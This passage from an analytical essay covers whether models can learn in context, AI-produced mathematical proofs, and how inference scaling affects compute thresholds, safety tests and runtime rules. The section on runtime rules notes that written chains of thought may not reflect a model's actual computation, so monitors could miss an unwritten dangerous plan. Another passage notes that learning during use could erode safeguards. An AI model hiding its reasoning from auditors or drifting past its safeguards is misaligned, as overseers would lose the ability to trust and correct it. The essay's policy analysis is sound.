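because (B + ΔB)a = Ba + B(a′ − a) = Ba′. The change has rank 1, which means that it is the product of a single column and a single row. It also depends on a, so each token needs a different one, and all of them disappear with the context. The algebra works equally well for a context that the model has understood and for one it has not. It supports Alex's comparison without showing how much a model can learn this way.

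Byrnes answered that a good textbook already contains the kind of explanation Alex had in mind. If no possible textbook could teach eigenvectors in one pass to a model that had never seen a matrix, the model could not write one for itself. Alex was somewhat less confident than before but still thought a suitable text might exist for a near-future model, and added that automating AI research might not require learning of that depth anyway.

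The dispute therefore depends on the third premise, specifically on whether a note can let a model use a new concept without working through all the underlying concepts again. Reasoning models already get around the depth limit for calculation by writing out steps, so they can easily do a long multiplication in twenty passes that they couldn't do in one. But they do this with concepts that training has put in the weights. An experiment with the model without linear algebra would be a good way to test whether notes can do the same for unfamiliar concepts that build on one another.

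### The mathematics of 2026

Byrnes also pointed to mathematicians, who seemed to him to agree that language models had not produced useful new conceptual frameworks. He wrote before most of this year's results. AI systems have since proved a long list of famous conjectures, some in runs that lasted days. If the weights stayed fixed during a run, as they normally do, the system could carry what it found into later steps only through text.

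The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in this way. The conjecture concerns polynomials of degree d whose variables are all 0 or 1 and whose values lie between 0 and 1. If the values vary by more than a negligible amount, at least one variable has a substantial influence on them. In PSI's proof, that influence is at least roughly 1/d⁶. It follows that quantum computers have no exponential advantage on yes-or-no questions about most random inputs. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the company's research system ran instances of a non-public Anthropic model. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026) reports that the system analysed existing results, proposed approaches, checked intermediate steps and completed a proof on the third day. It then improved the proof twice.

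This looks more like a long search with known ideas than the creation of a new field. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who co-proposed the conjecture, notes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that mathematicians had already proved many special cases. He thinks people would very likely have found the full proof given some more years. Other specialists soon understood the proof and wrote an exposition, which suggests that its ideas were not too far from theirs. Aaronson had not yet worked through the proof himself.

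Scientific American reports a similar pattern in the second round of First Proof, a test in which mathematicians set research problems for AI models. The models were especially good at finding obscure references and trying well-worn techniques on new problems. According to Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford, one model carried out a strategy that the people who set the problem had thought of but found too tedious. In a June IEEE Spectrum article that Willison (2026) quotes, Terence Tao expected a similar division of labour, with people taking the creative parts of large projects and AI doing most of the technical work.

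The best evidence for new ideas comes from the 372 results that OpenAI released on 6 October. They include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had spent much of her career working towards a proof, read it that evening, and Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) includes her first reactions. The proof relies on what she called a "completely new bizarre code", a recursive construction unlike the codes that specialists had tried. She found the paper so badly written that she needed AI help to read it. She asked OpenAI's Astra model what the central device was supposed to guarantee, and it answered by combining claims from all over the paper.

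Both parts of this story count against the strongest form of Byrnes's claim. The system that wrote the proof had to build on a construction that could not have been in its training data. Astra, which had almost certainly not trained on a paper released that day, could piece together an explanation of the construction from its context. But the code is only one new object in a theory that both models had already learned well. Learning it is a much smaller step than learning linear algebra would be for a model with no matrices in its training data.

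Other results are harder to judge. In November, OpenAI proved that the fastest possible method of multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n^(9/4) steps. Aaronson's *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) calls the lower bound the bigger shock, because he had never expected any bound above n² to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science. A proof that experts thought so remote may well contain new ideas, but their surprise doesn't show what those ideas are. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with Anthropic's models is 17.4 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson says mathematicians will probably need years to extract its ideas. By contrast, human experts had already unpacked an AI proof of the weaker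 quasi-Riemann hypothesis by October, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

A theorem may also be the wrong place to look for new concepts. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), the mathematician David Bessis describes one of his best results as shockingly easy to prove once the preliminaries are right. Much of the creative work in such a case is choosing the definitions, which a proof checker does not assess. Mathematicians will know more once they have had time to see whether constructions from the AI proofs are useful for other problems.

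### Turning search into weights

Reasoning at runtime can produce answers that a model can later learn from, even if the reasoning is not itself learning in the strict sense. Iterated distillation and amplification, a scheme associated with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, alternates two steps. Amplification uses extra computation to get better answers from a model than it gives unaided. Distillation trains the model to produce those answers directly, and the cycle repeats with the improved model.

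DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero (2017) is the standard example. Its network took a board position and estimated a probability for each move and who would win. Before each move in its training games, the program used the network to guide a search of 1,600 continuations, which produced better move probabilities than the network alone. After the game, training adjusted the network to match the search's probabilities and predict the actual winner. The improved network then made the search stronger in the next game.

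The final program had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when the network simply played its most probable move. Under the Elo formula, a gap of D points gives the weaker player an expected score of

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(D/400)),

which for 2,130 points is about one win in 211,000 games. Search at runtime was therefore still essential. The bare network was nevertheless about as strong as the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion in 2015 with the help of search. Training had put into the weights much of what the older program had to work out for every move.

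Developers of language models use the same two steps, though usually with fewer rounds of explicit distillation. For example, DeepSeek trained R1, and then smaller models, on correct solutions that a model had written. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning resembles a continuous version of these steps. But these models still need long chains of thought after training, so only part of the search has moved into the weights. DeepSeek's failure with tree search also shows that ordinary text has no equivalent to Go's quick and reliable way to tell who won.

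Lean gives mathematics such a test, and a company could train its next model on checked proofs much as AlphaGo Zero trained on finished games. This would be real learning by Byrnes's definition, because the weights change. But he doubts that a closed system of language models could invent useful concepts and train them into itself, and he notes that people made progress in mathematics for centuries without proof checkers.

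A company could also collect the successful work of its coding agents and train a new model on it every month. nathom argues in *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* that this would produce strong coding agents but could not fully automate jobs. The monthly training would improve the model's general understanding of the world, but its understanding of the particular situation would still exist only in the key-value cache. Successive models would learn from experience, but an agent halfway through a project would get no new training until the next release.

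### Updating weights during use

Updating the weights while a model works would remove the wait. The simplest method is to continue training on each new piece of information, but this tends to damage what the model already knows. Google's Titans design, from the end of 2024, confines the changes to a small memory network inside the model. When an input is surprising, the memory network adjusts its weights to store it, and older contents gradually fade. A later Google design, Hope, uses several blocks that update at different speeds. In one experiment, models had to learn two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. With ordinary in-context learning, models lost much of the first language when they learned the second, whereas a version of Hope with three update speeds kept nearly all of it.

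The largest Titans model had only 760 million weights. The approach also has a practical drawback. A company normally serves many users at once with a single set of weights, but here each user's copy of the memory would come to differ from the others and from the version that safety testers had examined.

Two studies from 2026 compare learning in weights with learning in context. One of them, *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?*, wrote invented facts into the weights of Qwen3 models one after another. Models trained only on a bare statement of each fact could recite it, but their accuracy was 27.4 percentage points lower when they had to use it. Training on varied restatements cut the gap to 5.4 points. After the models learned twenty more facts, accuracy had fallen to 1 percent for a fact learned from a bare statement and 46 percent for one learned from broader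 study material. When the researchers put a forgotten fact from the broader material back into the prompt, accuracy recovered to between 77 and 80 percent.

The forgotten facts were still in the weights, in a sense. The models still assigned them most of the probability that training had added, but later updates had led the models to give other answers to the questions that used to elicit them. In the bare-statement case, 70 percent of the wrong answers contained the most recently written fact. The study concludes that context is the more reliable channel for facts that have to survive later updates or combine with others. This weighs against the hope that updating weights alone will produce a system that learns as people do. It doesn't contradict Byrnes, whose argument concerns bodies of connected concepts rather than isolated facts, and who never claimed that current update methods are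 good enough.

For skills, by contrast, *Learning, Fast and Slow*, by Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, notes that context alone typically can't match the gains from training the weights. Their method quickly revises the text in the context in response to written feedback, while reinforcement learning slowly changes the weights. On reasoning tasks, it needed as little as a third of the training samples that reinforcement learning alone required, and it reached a higher final score. The weights also moved up to 70 percent less from the original model, by the researchers' measure, and the model forgot less. When the type of task kept changing, the combined method kept learning each new one, while reinforcement learning on the weights alone stalled.

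## What the shift means for regulation and safety testing

Laws on advanced AI mostly treat a model as finished when its developer stops training it, and they use the amount of training to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Such capabilities can put the model in the Act's systemic-risk class, whose providers have substantial risk-management duties. California's SB 53 combines thresholds for training compute (10²⁶ FLOP) and the developer's revenue. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Ord (2025) notes in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that thresholds let regulators single out a handful of powerful models and leave the great majority alone.

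The case against these thresholds runs as follows:

1. The law uses training compute as a proxy for capability.
2. Inference compute can replace training compute.
3. A model below the legal line can therefore perform like a model above it.

The argument applies less strongly to the EU than to California. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains that the 10²⁵ figure only creates a presumption, and that compute is one of several criteria in an annex to the Act. The EU's AI Office can also designate a model based on its capabilities. According to Ord, SB 53 would not allow regulators to switch to a capability test.

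### How much inference replaces training

Ord made the argument in February 2025, in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). His example was a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that uses 10,000 times as much inference compute and performs like one trained with 10²⁷. He also suggested a rule of thumb for comparing such models:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of inference.

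By this rule, 10,000 times the inference is equivalent to 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 orders of magnitude of training, so Ord rounds up slightly in his example. Matching three orders of training would take 3 ÷ 0.7 = 4.3 orders of inference, or about 19,000 times as much.

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, tested the exchange rate on public benchmark data. To score 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, the best models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens over the whole test, compared with 111,300 for those trained with about 10²⁵. Ruiloba Portilla puts the difference at 1.4 orders of magnitude. At that rate, a jump of three orders would take

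10^(3 × 1.4) ≈ 16,000

times as much inference, close to Ord's figure. However, 1.6 million is only about 14 times 111,300, or 1.16 orders of magnitude, which would bring the answer down to about 3,000. Both results fit an older estimate by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI, who found that one order of magnitude of training trades for one to two of inference. But their range is very wide, from 1,000 to 1,000,000 times for the three-order jump.

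Token counts probably overstate how much runtime compute is needed to make up for less training. Developers who increase training compute tenfold in the most efficient way make the model about three times larger, so the less heavily trained model would use about a third as much compute per token. Fourteen times the tokens would then take less than five times the compute. Few developers scale their models exactly this way, and Ruiloba Portilla had to rely on estimates of training compute for most closed models.

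Even Ord's multiplier of 10,000 is affordable on a single task. It turns a 9,000-token answer into 90 million tokens, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) already gives models up to 100 million tokens for one attempt at its longest cybersecurity test. If inference compute still substituted for training compute at the same rate at that scale, anyone able to pay for such a run could get much more out of a model than its training compute suggests.

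DeepSeek-R1 is a partial example. *The Inference Gap*, a paper by Caparelli Piochi presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, puts R1's training compute at about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a third of the EU threshold, and notes that R1 matched o1's reported performance. The EU's presumption therefore missed a model close to the best of its time. But the case does not show how much inference helped R1 match o1, because OpenAI has not published o1's training compute and R1 had efficient training as well as long chains of thought.

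### Where the gains flatten

Ord and Ruiloba Portilla nearly agree on the exchange rate, but they disagree about whether a model's gains flatten before it can make a jump of three orders of magnitude.

Ruiloba Portilla sorted test runs into bands by the number of tokens used and averaged the ten best scores in each. Scores levelled off at high token counts for models from every half-year period in the data. Models with more training compute also scored higher at any given token budget. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that a model's training limits how much inference can add, which makes Ord's jump from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ less of a worry, but still recommends that thresholds allow for some gain from inference.

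One comparison in the analysis is between two open OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which were released together. The larger one took nine times as much training compute and scored higher at every reasoning level. On SciCode, a scientific programming test, it gained about five times as much as the smaller model from each increase in tokens. The smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, apparently because the tasks were easy enough for it. On the hardest tasks, which regulators worry about most, extra inference may therefore be a poor substitute for training.

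The averages are weaker evidence for a ceiling than they look. The runs at high token counts come from different models than those at low counts, so the curve doesn't show what happens when one model gets more tokens. The data also leave out repeated sampling with selection, and most of the tests consist of science and mathematics questions. On most of the tests, scores peaked at higher token counts over time, so a ceiling measured on older models may be too low for newer ones.

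Ord had moderated his position by then. In February 2025 he wrote that inference scaling could "derail" governance by thresholds. In the October version he kept the example but argued that inference scaling "complicates" thresholds and that regulators need not abandon them. He pointed out that models with a lot of training compute can use extra inference too, so the most capable systems will probably still be above the threshold. He also repeated his February point that inference techniques reach plateaus.

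This is a good reason to keep thresholds as a first filter. Ansari (2026) reaches a similar view in *Beyond Training* and finds that the EU threshold, the revoked US reporting rule and the UK's emerging code attach no obligation to inference compute. Models just below a threshold still deserve attention, because Ruiloba Portilla's data suggest that extra inference can make up for a tenfold shortfall in training compute on some tests. A regulator who wants to catch every model that can perform like one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP may therefore need to set the threshold nearer 10²⁴.

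*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes measuring capability by a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute, much like Ord's rule of thumb. In February, Ord had objected to legal thresholds based on such a measure, because the same model would be above or below the threshold depending on how someone used it. He suggested a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, for models whose post-training prepares them for long reasoning, though he thought this would make the rules more complicated.

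The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Ruiloba Portilla was a fellow, has proposed stricter limits as part of an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The proposal would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training above 10²³ FLOP. R1's reasoning training, which used an estimated 6 × 10²³ FLOP, would have exceeded the second limit.

### Safety tests at different budgets

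The same problem affects safety tests. If testers stop a model after a million tokens and its users let it run for fifty million, the test may miss abilities that those users will find.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study at AISI, measured the effect by giving six models from OpenAI and Anthropic unusually large token budgets on five tests. When the text grew too long, the model summarised its earlier work and continued. The model could submit up to 999 answers to a task, and in half the runs the software showed it whether each one was right. The table shows the average gain over the budgets that published tests typically use, or over the largest of these where they vary.

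| Test | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget in the study (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
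| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The mathematics result is uncertain because the study used only 12 problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the model received feedback from the software on whether its answers were right, and 8.3 points when it did not. The study also scored the best answer a model submitted, whereas an ordinary user might not know which one to choose.

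Software engineering is less of an exception than the table suggests. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that performance on the two software tests rose by about 25 percent between 1 million and 10 million tokens. Most of that increase occurs within the range of published token budgets, so testers who choose a budget near the bottom of the range would miss it.

The effect is largest in cybersecurity. On AISI's set of short hacking tasks, all ten models' success rates were still rising at 50 million tokens, and models solved about 8 percent of the tasks only with 10 million tokens or more. AISI estimated that the best models' time horizon on these tasks, at an 80 percent success rate instead of METR's 50 percent, was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. In these runs, models were told when they had succeeded. This feedback is more realistic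 for hacking than for an exam because an attacker can usually see whether an attack has worked.

A small token budget cuts off the longest tasks first because they need the most tokens. AISI's simulated attack on a company network, called The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Small budgets can also make model progress look slower than it is. Among models from the past year, the growth trend in time horizons was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

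Some models did reach a plateau on The Last Ones. McFadyen and colleagues found that the oldest of five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, stopped improving at a low level, while the newest, Mythos Preview, levelled off after completing most of the 32 steps. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models also levelled off earlier than their successors. Because these experiments gave the same model more tokens, they are better evidence that weaker models have a ceiling than Ruiloba Portilla's averages are. They also show that the ceiling varies with the task and that models may reach it only with far more tokens than tests usually allow.

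Testing at large budgets is expensive because success rates on AISI's cyber tasks rise roughly with the logarithm of the budget, as o1's accuracy did. When estimating time horizons, AISI still limits models to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare them, although this understates what they can do. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate their time horizons. For other purposes, the institute now tests at several budgets and is trying to predict results at large budgets from cheaper runs.

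### Rules for runtime

European rules already deal with part of this problem. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which details the AI Act's requirements for the most advanced models, requires developers to account for inference compute, as Ord notes. Caparelli Piochi proposes three more specific rules, which could be technical annexes to the Code:

- Developers would declare the largest reasoning budget that a user can set for one call to the model, and auditors could check the claim against logs.
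- They would run tests for dangerous capabilities at that maximum.
- For high-risk uses, they would keep full records of the model's reasoning and give auditors access on request.

The first two rules would fix the simplest mistake, testing a model at a lower setting than the one on sale. But a limit on each call does not limit an agent that makes hundreds of calls for one task. Caparelli Piochi describes this problem but does not extend the declaration to cover it. A limit on total tokens per task would be closer to what AISI measures. Developers of open-weight models can publish a recommended budget, but they can't enforce it once people run the model on their own machines.

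The third rule depends on whether the written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer. Caparelli Piochi acknowledges that visible chains of thought sometimes differ from what determines a model's output, and that researchers have not solved this problem. An auditor could still use a log to see which tools an agent used and what plans it wrote down, but the absence of a written dangerous plan would not prove that the model was not following one.

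Ansari reviewed twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting AI at runtime and found that commercial systems already provide the technical basis for fifteen, assuming a cooperative company and users of limited skill. None was adequate against a state that runs its own models.

### Copies, stolen weights and internal models

Inference scaling would also change how quickly a new model affects the world. Once training ends, a company can use the same chips to run many copies of the model. If each copy needs 100 times as much inference compute, chips that could have run a million copies can run only 10,000. Ord argues that the first human-level systems might then cost more than human workers, which would give researchers and governments time to study them before they spread. Current agents appear to cost a few percent of what a human would cost for tasks the agents can do, so inference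 per task would have to increase greatly to produce that delay.

Stolen weights would be less valuable to a thief who wanted to run a popular service, because inference would still have to be paid for. Models with open weights would likewise be less useful to people who can't afford long reasoning. But someone who needs help with a few dangerous tasks, such as obtaining a biological weapon, can spend heavily on each one. Ord added this exception in October 2025. It weakens the case for relaxing security, since more models could reach a dangerous level on those tasks. Inference is also easier than training to spread across many data centres, so governments would find it harder to track.

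Companies can also use long reasoning internally, to produce training data for the next model or in repeated rounds of distillation. That computation counts towards the EU threshold. According to Ord, however, the Act requires oversight only when a company places the model on the EU market, so a company could develop a much stronger model for its own use without outsiders knowing. Ansari cites a legal analysis by Matteo Pistillo, who finds that the Act does apply to internal use, with narrow exceptions. Ansari adds that even on that reading, the duties for internal use are undeveloped with respect to inference.

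The US bills of 2026 differ on this point. According to Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, the original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and allowed regulators to adjust that number. Its duties also increased with the size of the developer. Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, has since revised it, and two other bills have followed. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government testers inside companies to examine models before internal use as well. It would also allow limits on how fast capabilities grow and on development inputs, which could include the inference compute a laboratory uses to train its next model. Most of its measures would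 take 18 months to start.

### Models that change in use

Tests before deployment are most informative when the weights stay fixed, because the deployed model then has the same weights as the tested one (W in the notation S(W, n, M)). Testers can raise the token budget, n, until scores flatten or they run out of money. Memory files, M, complicate testing, since an agent with a year of notes may do things that a copy without them cannot. But testers can copy the notes, delete them or give the model examples of notes it is likely to accumulate.

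If the weights change during use, as in Google's Titans design, each user's copy drifts from the tested version. Giving the original test a larger token budget would not reveal what the model might learn later. Ansari notes that further training by a user can remove a model's safeguards, and learning during use could in principle do the same without anyone intending it.

A compute threshold would be a poor way to decide when to test such a model again. Suppose a model with DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active weights and 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training updated its weights on every token it processed. At six FLOP per active weight, each token would add about 2.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP. The model would cross the EU threshold after

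(10²⁵ − 3.3 × 10²⁴) ÷ (2.2 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3 × 10¹³ tokens.

One copy handling a million tokens a day would take about 80,000 years to reach the threshold, even if its behaviour changed greatly in the first week. If the company instead merged the updates from many copies that together handled a trillion tokens a day, the model would reach the threshold in a month. Regulators would need to base retesting on changes in the model's behaviour, or require companies to keep learned updates separate so that testers can examine them and switch them off.
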